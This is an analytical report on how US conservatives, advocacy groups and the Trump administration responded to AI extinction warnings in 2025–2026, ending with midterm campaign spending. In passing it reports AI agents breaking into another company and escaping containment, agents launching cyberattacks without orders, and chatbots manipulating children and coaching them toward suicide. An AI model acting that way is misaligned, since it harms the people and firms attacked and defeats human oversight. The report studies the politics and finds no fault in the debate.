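Bannon uses apocalyptic language more freely than most safety advocates. "We are summoning the demon," he told the writer of Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), a few days after a conservative conference in December 2025. He called AI the most important thing happening in the history of *Homo sapiens*. But he kept returning to the question of who runs the country, the "tech bros" or the American people. He calls the danger "technofeudalism", which The American Conservative explains as wealthy technology interests using AI to control ordinary Americans.

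The Blaze writer, who co-founded an AI company, divides the right's concerns about AI into material and spiritual ones. The material concerns are about water, electricity and jobs. The spiritual ones are about whether superintelligence would be a god or an antichrist, whether today's chatbots are a demonic influence, and whose values chatbots should have. The writer says both kinds are ultimately about whether a few people or many will hold power.

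Bannon takes up grievances from both. He tells reporters that data centres are draining the aquifers, a complaint the Blaze writer considers essentially fake, since by reasonable estimates American data centres use about 0.2 percent of the country's fresh water. Because Bannon combines so many complaints, his success with his audience doesn't show that the warning about human extinction is what persuades them, though it does suggest that they will tolerate it.

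Allen, who works with Bannon on the podcast, wrote *Dark Aeon*, a book attacking transhumanism. He told Woolf that trying to create something greater than the human mind, "a de facto God", was among the most blasphemous things anyone could do. He added that even a committed atheist should find it disturbing.

Allen's objection differs from the usual safety argument. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed every instruction and never harmed anyone, many safety researchers would be relieved, but Allen would still object that the company had made an idol. The two sides can therefore agree on stopping superintelligence but disagree about a law that lets a company release it after enough tests.

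Allen also told Woolf that people look to politicians for signals about what to think. He said Donald Trump was signalling that the technology billionaires were the good guys, while Marsha Blackburn and Marjorie Taylor Greene were signalling the opposite. If he is right, some conservatives accept a warning about AI because it comes from Bannon or Blackburn.

### Made in God's image

Brendan Steinhauser, the Republican strategist who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that evangelical unease about AI starts from the belief that God made humans in his image and gave them a special place on Earth, and that nothing else should supersede them. He thought this was the central issue for the right, and called it a question of "man's place in the cosmos".

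His wife, Randan Steinhauser, leads the alliance's work with religious groups. Shortly before the midterms, she told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that Christians who know what is happening have a moral obligation to "stand up and fight for humanity". She starts from the same belief about creation, but her conclusion is very close to the extinction statement.

Catholics can cite *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on humanity in the age of AI. The American Conservative reports that the right's AI skeptics received it well. Many of them draw on Christian social thought and remember how globalisation took factory jobs from American towns. An appeal to human dignity fits both concerns. Campaigners can use it to object to a machine that replaces mankind, an employer who treats workers as replaceable, or a chatbot that poses as a teenager's only friend. Because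 these objections share a principle, a campaigner can start with any of them and move on to the others.

But the principle doesn't determine which laws to support. In May 2025 a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House urging caution, but said they wanted the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly" and did not want it to slow down. One signatory, pastor and teacher Jeff Grenell, told Woolf that he worried about AI replacing critical thought. He advises the pastors he trains to let AI write an outline but never a manuscript. Grenell wants better sermons, whereas Allen, who also objects to AI on religious grounds, thinks the whole enterprise is blasphemous.

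The appeal may not be especially conservative either, since "dehumanizing" did slightly better with liberals in Engagious's dial tests.

### Two alliances with different first messages

The Alliance for Secure AI introduced itself in June 2025 with a six-figure advertising campaign in the Washington area. The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) describes two ads. The Fox News and Newsmax ad opened with a podcast clip in which Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk, "What are the odds of killer robots annihilating humanity?" Musk answered, "Likely 20 percent." Bannon then warned about tech workers losing their jobs. The MSNBC and CNN ad showed the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein and Senator Bernie Sanders talking about jobs.

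A group led by a Republican strategist aimed its message about killer robots at conservatives rather than at its other audience, which is nearly the opposite of what people who blame extinction framing would recommend. It also used the voice of Cruz, who had mocked fears of a "murderous robot" less than two years earlier.

The choice may have been a mistake. Musk was one of the three executives whose warnings failed to move conservatives in the dial tests a year later. The advertisement also changed both the speaker and the message, so even a good response could have been due to Musk and Bannon rather than to what they said. But Steinhauser evidently didn't believe that merely mentioning annihilation would put Republicans off, and he has worked in conservative politics for nearly two decades. He was an early organiser of the Tea Party, the anti-tax movement that began in 2009, and later managed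 a Senate campaign for John Cornyn of Texas.

Alliance for Secure AI still lists testing advanced models first in *Our Priorities*, but it has since added other messages. It has criticised Meta and OpenAI over harm to children, and in March 2026 it launched JobLoss.ai, a website that counts jobs lost partly to AI. The count had passed 127,000 by April, according to the Wikipedia article *Alliance for Secure AI*. The group's communications chief, Peyton Hornberger, told Woolf that critics of AI have "two big buckets" of concerns, one for immediate harms and one for existential and long-term risks.

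Randan Steinhauser, a conservative campaigner, took up the issue because she worried about people losing control of AI. She told Shapira that two years earlier she hadn't been following AI at all. When she read that people might build something they could no longer control, she wanted to get on the rooftops and yell. She is only one person, and she is married to the group's chief executive, but the message that supposedly repels conservatives persuaded her.

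The Alliance for a Better Future made protecting families its starting point. It grew out of a chat group of conservative policy specialists who had fought the moratorium on state AI laws, and it went public on 23 March 2026. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, Littlejohn, who chairs its policy council, writes that the group wants to protect families from AI designed to exploit them, protect workers and creators, and have America lead in AI while keeping the technology under democratic control. He doesn't mention extinction. The group used the slogan "no preemption without protection" in Congress and sought age limits on AI companions in the states.

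The group's launch video featured parents who had testified to Congress that chatbots had hurt their children and even coached them to suicide, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026). The Daily Signal reported that the group also publicised a poll in which 77 percent of voters preferred a candidate who protects minors to one who wants no restrictions on AI. The poll shows that protecting children is popular, but not that it is a better argument than extinction, because the poll's alternative was no restrictions at all.

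Even this group hints at the larger fear of losing control of AI, asking in a video, "Are we going to control AI, or is AI going to control us?" (Axios, *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*, 2026). Brad Littlejohn told The American Conservative that even AI's builders can't say where it is going, then immediately turned to the harm it already does to children, workers and communities.

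The two alliances' choices probably reflect who founded them as much as what conservatives want to hear. The members of the Alliance for a Better Future include the Family Policy Alliance, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Institute for Family Studies, which worked on family issues long before chatbots existed. They would probably lead with harm to children even if warnings of extinction polled well. They also want a different remedy, age limits on AI companions. Those limits wouldn't stop a company from building superintelligence, so groups seeking them have little need to argue about superintelligence.

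More is known about the groups' spending than about their donors. The Alliance for a Better Future planned to spend at least eight figures on lobbying and publicity in 2026, according to Axios, far more than the Alliance for Secure AI spent on its first advertisements. Neither Axios nor Littlejohn names a donor to the Alliance for a Better Future in describing its launch. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, presented the spending as a response to technology companies paying millions for "regulatory and legal amnesty".

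### Humans First and its origins

Money was the main issue for a third group, Humans First. It grew out of a project that the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, had set up with early funding from Open Philanthropy. In March 2026 it held a meeting in a New York church hall. Allen represented MAGA, and one of the organisers, Jeremy Ornstein, came from the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. A month later Humans First became an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said that uniting left and right had been a great idea in theory, but that in practice "our lexicon is different".

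Other Trump supporters called the group astroturf, a fake grassroots campaign. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, argued there in *Astroturf and EA Dollars* that effective altruists had recruited Allen to sell their programme to the right. The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, made a broader charge of hiring "enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship". The headline figure in the Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* is a poor measure of lobbying, because donors had only promised $37.8 billion of it and the $5.9 billion already spent included ordinary charitable grants.

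Kremer replied that Dustin Moskovitz had given the Center for AI Safety nothing for several years and that Humans First had separated from the center before she joined. "I'm not for sale," she said. She had come to the issue through stories of chatbots manipulating children and helping adults commit crimes or take their own lives, so her case for regulation did not depend on effective altruist ideas. Her critics mostly attacked the group's origins. Their criticism is better explained by distrust of particular messengers than by objections to talk of extinction, although The Dossier did call the people behind the group "doomsayers".

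On 18 May 2026, Humans First published a letter asking Trump to require government approval of the most powerful models before release. More than 60 people signed, including Bannon, Steinhauser, Miller and dozens of pastors and regional activists. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the signatories warned of risks involving cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, banks, elections, biological weapons and the military, and compared the controls they sought to those on nuclear material. Miller had opened with extinction at the conference, but in this letter to Trump he endorsed a case based on security.

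Two weeks later, Trump issued an order on early access to models. The letter may not have influenced him much, since his officials were already arguing over such an order and he didn't make approval compulsory, which the signatories had asked for.

### Converts and traitors

Anton Leicht objects that political operatives can tell when this sort of campaigning is insincere. In *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, Leicht described AI policy groups that had sympathized with Democrats for years and began calling their projects "America First" once Trump won. Many of their staff had recently moved from San Francisco to Washington and knew few people in either party. Leicht argued that the administration might have seen these groups as neutral experts before the change, but would now see them as clumsy political players.

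Trying to win over Republicans could also lose advocates the support of Democrats. Leicht argued that Republicans will trust converts only if they have made a significant sacrifice, which usually means offending Democrats. He thought the most likely outcome was that advocates would fail to change Republican policy but still sound right-wing enough for Democrats to reject them.

Opponents can also use borrowed arguments. After advocates had spent months saying that America must win the AI race, the administration used the same language to justify scrapping Biden's limits on chip exports, which most of those advocates had wanted to keep. Leicht still saw common ground with Republicans on competition with China and on jobs, but none on treaties with China or extensive oversight of AI companies, both of which Miller asked for.

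The campaigners' best answer is that they aren't converts. Steinhauser co-founded a super PAC called Americans for AI Safety in early 2024, when Biden was president. His co-founder was already describing him as a conservative then, according to VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*. Littlejohn's allies come from established conservative institutions. People like these are the credible ambassadors Leicht said the field lacked.

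That answer works less well for some of their allies. Miller warned his Christian audience about a false god, but later told a reader that he had considered himself an atheist for decades and was now an agnostic. Shapira, who describes himself as apolitical and has voted for both parties, told the Steinhausers that he had recently declared himself a Republican because AI safety was becoming tied to Senate Democrats. Brendan Steinhauser congratulated him, though Leicht would presumably have advised against it.

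Steinhauser answered the worry about partisanship by saying that the movement really was bipartisan. He named Ron DeSantis and Hawley as Republicans who had got the issue right early, and said others were following more slowly. But they may be unusual Republicans. In Monte Caseros Total's *El nuevo grupo de seguridad de IA lanza la compra de anuncios*, a Spanish version of The Hill's article, Steinhauser describes some opponents of the moratorium, including Greene and her fellow Republican Thomas Massie, as slightly odd, slightly radical people of principle who will stand up to their own party. Most Republican legislators won't, so campaigners still need an argument that persuades them.

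## The White House attack on AI "doomers" in September 2026

In September 2026 a warning that AI could kill everyone reached a far larger audience than earlier ones had, and within a week Donald Trump told Americans it was a hoax. No experiment on AI messages has combined a warning like this with a party leader's response. Engagious's focus groups heard warnings but no such response, and Cohen's students learned their party's position without first hearing a frightening message. September is therefore the closest thing to a natural test of the claim about extinction framing, though a rough one, because the whole country heard the same news at once and AI systems had caused real trouble that summer.

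### From a resignation to a "hoax"

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Some of his former colleagues backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence.

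Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's nearly identical post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mrinank Sharma's warning when he left Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. The message had hardly changed, so something else must explain most of the difference. Lichtenberg points out that Americans had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, so Coxon's readers already distrusted the industry. He adds that repetition can make a claim seem plausible whether or not it's true. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face in July, and that month more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

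On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging companies and governments to slow the rate at which AI models improve. In *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, written for The American Conservative, Nicastro (2026) summarised Amodei's warning that the world otherwise risked economic disruption, devastating cyber and biological attacks, and loss of control over AI. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea of a slowdown. Warnings from the same three men had not moved conservatives in Engagious's July focus groups.

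Trump reacted almost at once. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports that on Sunday 13 September he described calls to regulate AI as "treasonous". The next day he wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. In another post he said the only "guardrails" AI needed were "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

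That same Monday, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put the call on speaker. Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over" and called the whole thing a hoax. He said "we have to be careful", but that this was no reason to stop an industry, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

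Trump's first reported attack came five days after Coxon's post but only a day after Amodei asked for a slowdown. Basu (2026) reported for Axios, in *I am the Hoax Buster*, that Trump asked why executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies and argued that slowing down would waste America's lead over China. The timing and the argument suggest that the proposed slowdown provoked him at least as much as the prediction of doom. He may also have replied because an election was seven weeks away and Democrats were quoting Coxon.

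### What officials said against the doomers

Officials soon directed their attacks at effective altruism. A Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) had described an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

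A week later, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that Trump's allies wanted to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". A memo on effective altruism also circulated in the White House that week. The memo called the movement alarmist, globalist and cult-like, according to Yáñez-Richards, and accused it of preferring to save "shrimp over families", according to Khaleej Times. Altman and Amodei had just told the United Nations Security Council that no state or company could manage AI's risks alone, which probably helps explain the word "globalist".

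The table sorts these attacks under the three familiar charges.

| Speaker | Left-wing | Regulatory | Elitist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | "Radical Left Dumocrats" invented the danger, as with the "Global Warming Scam" | Regulation is "treasonous"; a smart president is guardrail enough | Little, beyond suspicion of executives who ask for rules |
| Pentagon officials | Effective altruism is the opposite of "Americanism" | The United States must stay "AI DOMINANT" | "Sanctimonious rhetoric"; "defective altruism" |
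| White House memo | Globalist | At odds with Trump's economic agenda | Cult-like; "shrimp over families" |
| Shyam Sankar, technology chief of Palantir, a defence contractor | AI safety increasingly resembles Marxism-Leninism | None reported | None reported |
| David Sacks | Former Biden officials take part | Tougher rules would hold America back against its rivals | A well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" |

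Trump's main charge, that the danger is imaginary, fits under none of these headings. It is the charge most directly about extinction, and Trump had not made it in his January 2025 order, nor had Vance in Paris. By September 2026, the president himself was giving the public a cue to reject the extinction message, which is the strongest evidence that the message can do political damage. But Trump had already revoked Biden's reporting rules and declined to make government testing compulsory, so it's hard to name a safety law he would have signed in August but not in September.

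The charge that effective altruists are left-wing has some basis. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of them leaned left. They were also mostly white, male and highly educated, with an average age of 32. Conservative critics also object to the movement's moral philosophy. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* calls the movement a "secular cult" that puts calculation above family, God and country, and says its intellectual father, Peter Singer, denies newborn babies the same claim to life as self-aware people.

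The line about shrimp has a similar origin. In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, the conservative blogger DataRepublican traces it to research by Rethink Priorities that tried to compare how much the welfare of different species matters. The blogger interprets the research as implying that 32 shrimp count as much as one human, but concedes that the researchers deny setting any absolute exchange rate.

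A conservative could hold all of this against effective altruists even if none of them had ever mentioned AI. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused them of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the armed forces, which sounds like a reference to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for some purposes. That quarrel isn't about extinction either. However, officials would hardly have spent a week attacking a charitable movement that only funded malaria nets. They attacked it because of its warnings about AI, though most of their criticism was about its views on babies, animals and borders.

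### Republicans in Congress

Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the cable channel MS NOW they took AI's risks seriously, which the channel called an unusually broad break with Trump. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota described Trump's stance as "the least popular position in America". Thom Tillis of North Carolina said "it's not a hoax", and suggested that whoever was telling Trump it was should look at what Anthropic and others had seen. Ralph Norman of South Carolina and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey, two House members usually close to Trump, also disagreed with him. Norman said he didn't regard the concerns as a hoax, and Van Drew warned colleagues against being "cavalier".

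John Kennedy of Louisiana came closest to the extinction message. He spoke of a "Terminator risk", in which AI systems become something like an independent species that no longer works for people. He was also promoting his kill-switch bill, which he asked the Senate to pass that week. Josh Hawley, who also had a bill, and Nick Langworthy of New York argued that Congress had a proper role in regulating AI.

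Other Republicans thought the companies were after money. In interviews for Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), they gave different versions of that suspicion:

- Ted Cruz of Texas heard "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to lock in their dominance.
- Rick Scott of Florida said that companies had often asked him for regulation when he was governor, and that they meant they didn't want competition. He added that people with families shouldn't build something that would kill them.
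- Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for their own future security products. He opposed slowing down because China wouldn't, but wanted them to put their engineering effort into safety.

Cruz had called the danger "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post, and Trump's posts don't seem to have changed his mind. Cruz seems to have believed both that the danger was real and that AI companies were exploiting it. He had accused the companies of regulatory capture in 2024, and he kept negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. Scott's remark about families asked why anyone who believed in the danger would carry on, which also makes little sense as a denial of it.

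On 15 September, Speaker Mike Johnson said Trump had meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". On that interpretation, a Republican could reject extinction as a hoax and still support laws on hacking, data centres or children. In his remarks, Johnson set aside the extreme claim without disputing the milder ones, which does not fit the argument that extinction talk discredited the rest of AI safety policy by association. The House then recessed until after the election without taking up a safety bill.

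The lawmakers' defiance is some evidence, though not strong, against a simple theory of elite cues. About 270 Republicans sat in Congress, and those willing to contradict the president to a reporter are unlikely to be typical. Tillis was retiring. Nearly all the year's primaries were over, so Trump couldn't quickly punish anyone else with a primary defeat like the one Robert Inglis suffered over climate change. Telling a reporter that the risks are serious also doesn't commit a member to supporting a law.

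We also can't tell which warning these Republicans were responding to. Coxon and Amodei had predicted catastrophe, but OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company. Tillis referred to what the companies had seen, which sounds more like evidence from incidents and tests than a forecast. The conservatives in Engagious's August focus groups had also responded to an account of the break-in. Coxon's resignation would have been a better test of extinction framing if no agent had escaped.

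Some Republican donors worried about the politics. One told Politico that "while AI may not kill us all, it might kill vulnerable Republicans this year," a remark repeated in The Daily Beast's *MAGA Donors Turn on Trump Over Key Issue*. Another thought the president should have shown more sympathy for people's anxieties. A third dismissed the subject, saying that voters cared about data centres and the price of diesel. The New Republic's *Trump’s Angry Tirades on AI Accidentally Wreck GOP’s Midterm Strategy* argued that vulnerable Republicans had been trying to look tough on data-centre costs when Trump announced that no oversight was needed.

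Evidence on the public's reaction is limited. Forlini wrote that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign, and cited Politico's finding that 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But Politico polled too early to measure the campaign's effect, and the later polls by party are hard to compare with it. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found that AI's salience rose more in one week than in the previous year. If that is right, Coxon's warning briefly made voters care about AI, which advocates had failed to do however they framed the issue.

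### Whether the industry drove the backlash

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), an article in the newsletter Model Republic, attributes much of the online attack on AI safety to people with a stake in the industry. Using AI tools, Johnston searched X for the typical arguments of the backlash, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts that promoted these arguments. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or argued that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. Posts on all nine lines increased sharply right after Coxon resigned.

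The most active accounts included the White House, the *All-In* podcast, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and political groups with industry ties such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. Johnston concluded that these critics were running a coordinated campaign for people with money at stake, which is what they accused safety advocates of doing.

Johnston shows fairly well who the vocal critics were. He doesn't show that anyone paid for the posts or directed them, and one would expect a sudden increase after the year's most widely read post on AI even if the critics were acting separately. He acknowledges that some heavy posters had no known links to the industry, and that a few were on the left and dismissed the fears as corporate hype. Johnston also has a side in this dispute, since he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns to hold AI companies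 to their safety promises.

DataRepublican gives the opposite account, in which prominent Democrats, AI executives and people in the safety movement took up Coxon's post so quickly that right-wing users suspected a campaign. Those users looked into who funded the people calling for a slowdown, and kept coming across effective altruism. Here too, the evidence of coordination is mostly that many people with shared interests said similar things at the same time. Sacks and his co-hosts had called the warnings a "psyop" connected with the election. Both sides have rich backers, as Johnston concedes about his own, but neither has shown that the other's alarm is insincere.

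The industry was also divided, so its influence alone is a poor explanation for Trump's decision. Amodei, Altman and Musk, who run three of the leading AI companies, had asked for a slower pace, and Musk was a Trump donor. Huang, whose company sells them chips, and many technology investors did not want a slowdown. Even within Palantir, Sankar compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism while his chief executive, Alex Karp, called for AI to be nationalised. Trump's choice of allies among them fits what he already wanted. Basu thinks Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement, and the warnings as an attempt to deny him credit for it.

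### The effective altruists' reply

Singer at first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. He asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could oppose effectiveness, and pointed to the charity evaluator GiveWell, which estimates that donations to the groups it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. Singer didn't disown the concern about AI, noting that Alan Turing had warned in the 1950s that machines might displace their creators. He thought the movement's work on AI was what had angered the administration.

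Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism was more conciliatory. He told AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them in good faith, and that effective altruists could explain them better. He also objected to equating effective altruism with AI safety. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the giving pledge Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader or spokesperson, but said this meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Amodei avoids the effective altruist label and has distanced himself from the movement.

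These replies answer the charge that the movement is a cult better than they answer the political charge. Robinson's point that global health gets much more money than AI won't reassure a Republican who fears that the AI money will pay for regulation. In October Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at the movement's conference in New York, described the extinction message's effect on him. He recalled that it was "a little bit off-putting" when AI became a major cause, but he now thinks he was wrong. So the subject can put off even sympathetic people for reasons unrelated to party, and they can later change their minds.

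The Economist, in a leader reprinted by Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, judged the administration's attacks too crude and credited effective altruists with predicting AI's rapid progress. But it agreed with critics that the movement's reasoning can lead to odd conclusions and gives too little weight to duties such as looking after one's family. Conservatives will recognise that last complaint in the memo's line about shrimp, however unfair the line is.

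### The accord and the task force

Trump kept calling the doomsday predictions a hoax while taking steps to deal with dangerous AI. On the Saturday after his posts, he said he would create an "AI Force" and appoint an "AI Czar". On 29 September, he signed the voluntary accord on safety teams and auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists Anthropic among the six companies that signed it. Axios had reported the campaign against Anthropic's chief executive five days before the signing. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of the Super Intelligence Force.

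Trump's AI task force, apparently the same body, met in November to discuss cyberattacks by AI agents acting without orders. By then, OpenAI and other companies had disclosed further cases of agents breaking out, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after outside researchers had found them. Members discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of being sued. They also heard about progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Emil Michael, the task force's vice chair, who had called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian two months earlier, briefed the members.

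The administration mocked the warning that AI would escape human control, then worked on how to respond when AI agents did. Michael could object that a break-in at a technology company is very different from the end of humanity. It is, but the policies for addressing the two overlap a good deal. Anyone worried about extinction would also want developers to report when their systems break out, and Biden's order had required companies to report the results of their safety tests.

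The administration more or less rejected the extinction framing and accepted similar measures on other grounds, as one would expect if the framing were the obstacle. But it would probably have done almost the same if the obstacle were the burden of the remedies, since everything it accepted was voluntary. On 28 September, the day before Trump signed the accord, OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model because it had seemed too dangerous in testing. Such incidents could also have pushed the White House towards the accord and the task force, even if Coxon had never written about extinction.

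A compulsory reporting rule would help show which explanation is right. If the task force imposed one on AI companies because of cyberattacks, that would suggest the administration cares more about which danger is cited than about the burden on companies. As of the November meeting, the administration had announced no such requirement, and IBTimes UK noted that the law protecting companies that voluntarily share information about cyberattacks was due to lapse in early December.

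## What the November 2026 midterm elections add

On 3 November 2026, seven weeks after Trump called the danger from AI a hoax, Democrats won control of the House and the governorships of Texas and Georgia. Campaigns talked about AI far more than in any earlier election, but mostly to attack data centres. Warnings of extinction seem to have been a small part of the campaign, so the results can't show how Republican voters react to them. The campaign is more useful as evidence of which arguments campaigners thought worth paying for, and which party took up the cause of limiting AI.

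### The two funding networks

Two networks of super PACs, both with a lot of money from the AI industry, fought over regulation. Leading the Future wants light rules and a national standard that overrides state laws. By 29 October it had raised about $125.8 million, according to DeSmog's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026). Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, together with their venture fund, gave $100 million of that. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

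Public First, a network run by former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, wants stricter AI rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave it $1 million. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections.

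Each network has a Democratic arm and a Republican arm. The table uses the spending and results that NDTV Profit published about two days after the vote.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Some Democrats it backed | Jared Moskowitz, Jimmy Panetta, Ben McAdams | Manny Rutinel, Scott Wiener, Valerie Foushee |
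| Some Republicans it backed | Cindy Hyde-Smith, and Darline Graham through linked groups | Celeste Maloy |

Leading the Future's record looks better, but it backed many candidates in safe seats. Someone who picks 48 candidates who each have a 90 percent chance of winning can expect about 43 victories without spending anything. When Sledge analysed both networks' filings shortly before the election, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, where the voters all belong to one party or lean towards it.

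The most expensive of those primaries was for a Democratic seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

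### The South Carolina Senate race

The industry's largest spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Building the Future, a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator, Darline Graham, in the final weeks, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Andrews, who also campaigned for better protection of children online and phone-free schools, won the election.

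Carson concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you." But the money came because Graham was already in trouble, so her defeat doesn't show that the money or her views on AI hurt her. Republicans also lost in Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott had turned against data centres and announced that the state would stop issuing permits for them. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only", so voters may not have believed him. Still, if data centres had decided both races, Abbott's change of position would probably have helped him.

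Stan also cites a Fortune tally in which most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. A national swing against the party would produce that result regardless of its candidates' views on AI.

### What the advertisements said

During the general election campaign, Democrats spent $140 million on advertisements mentioning data centres and Republicans spent $28 million. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) took these figures from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising. In Ohio, Democrats spent nearly $28 million on these advertisements and Republicans spent nothing.

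The gap had opened late, as advertisers spent over $22 million supporting Republicans and over $21 million supporting Democrats from January to August, according to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). More than half the Republican money went to Georgia, where outside groups used data centres to attack Burt Jones, a Republican candidate for governor, before he lost his primary.

The parties made nearly the same arguments. A group supporting David Crowley, the Democratic candidate for governor of Wisconsin, promised he would stop data centres from making "energy bills skyrocket". Donalds promised to protect Florida families from data centres that "jack up utility rates". Common Dreams' *GOP Accused of Trying to 'Pull Wool Over the Eyes'* reports that Crowley's Republican opponent, Tom Tiffany, called him "Data Center David".

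Many Republicans joined in at the local level too. Greenwood (2026), in *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*, reported that 717 campaigns had run digital advertisements about data centres by September, 342 of them Democratic and 236 Republican. Only 10 defended data centres, while 636 criticised them or asked for more regulation.

Pew Research Center's *On Facebook and Instagram, Political Ads Are Increasingly Critical of Data Centers* (2026) is the most detailed study of the advertisements' content. Pew used an AI model to classify 13,956 political advertisements that mentioned data centres, dating from late July to late October. Large corporations came up in 30 percent of them, energy use in 24 percent, the environment in 17 percent and water in 15 percent. Of the advertisements promoting a candidate, 72 percent promoted Democrats and 15 percent Republicans. Advertisements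 from the two parties were similarly critical, and fewer than 1 percent supported data centres.

The industry made its own case without naming candidates. AdImpact found no advertisements that were openly positive about data centres, but DeSmog found some from Build American AI, a group linked to Leading the Future. Build American AI spent over $5 million in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas on messages about the "electricians, engineers, manufacturers" that data centres employ.

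| Subject | How often advertisers raised it | Republicans and Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | $173 million of advertisements in the general election | Democrats spent five times as much as Republicans; both were critical |
| Electricity | Energy use in 24% of Pew's sample | Both promised to hold down bills |
| Jobs | No overall share published; commoner in advertisements that supported data centres | An industry group made the case without endorsing anyone |
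| Children | Some candidates; no separate count | No breakdown |
| China | No separate count | Trump and many other Republicans used the argument, but no count covers advertisements |
| Extinction | No separate count | No breakdown |

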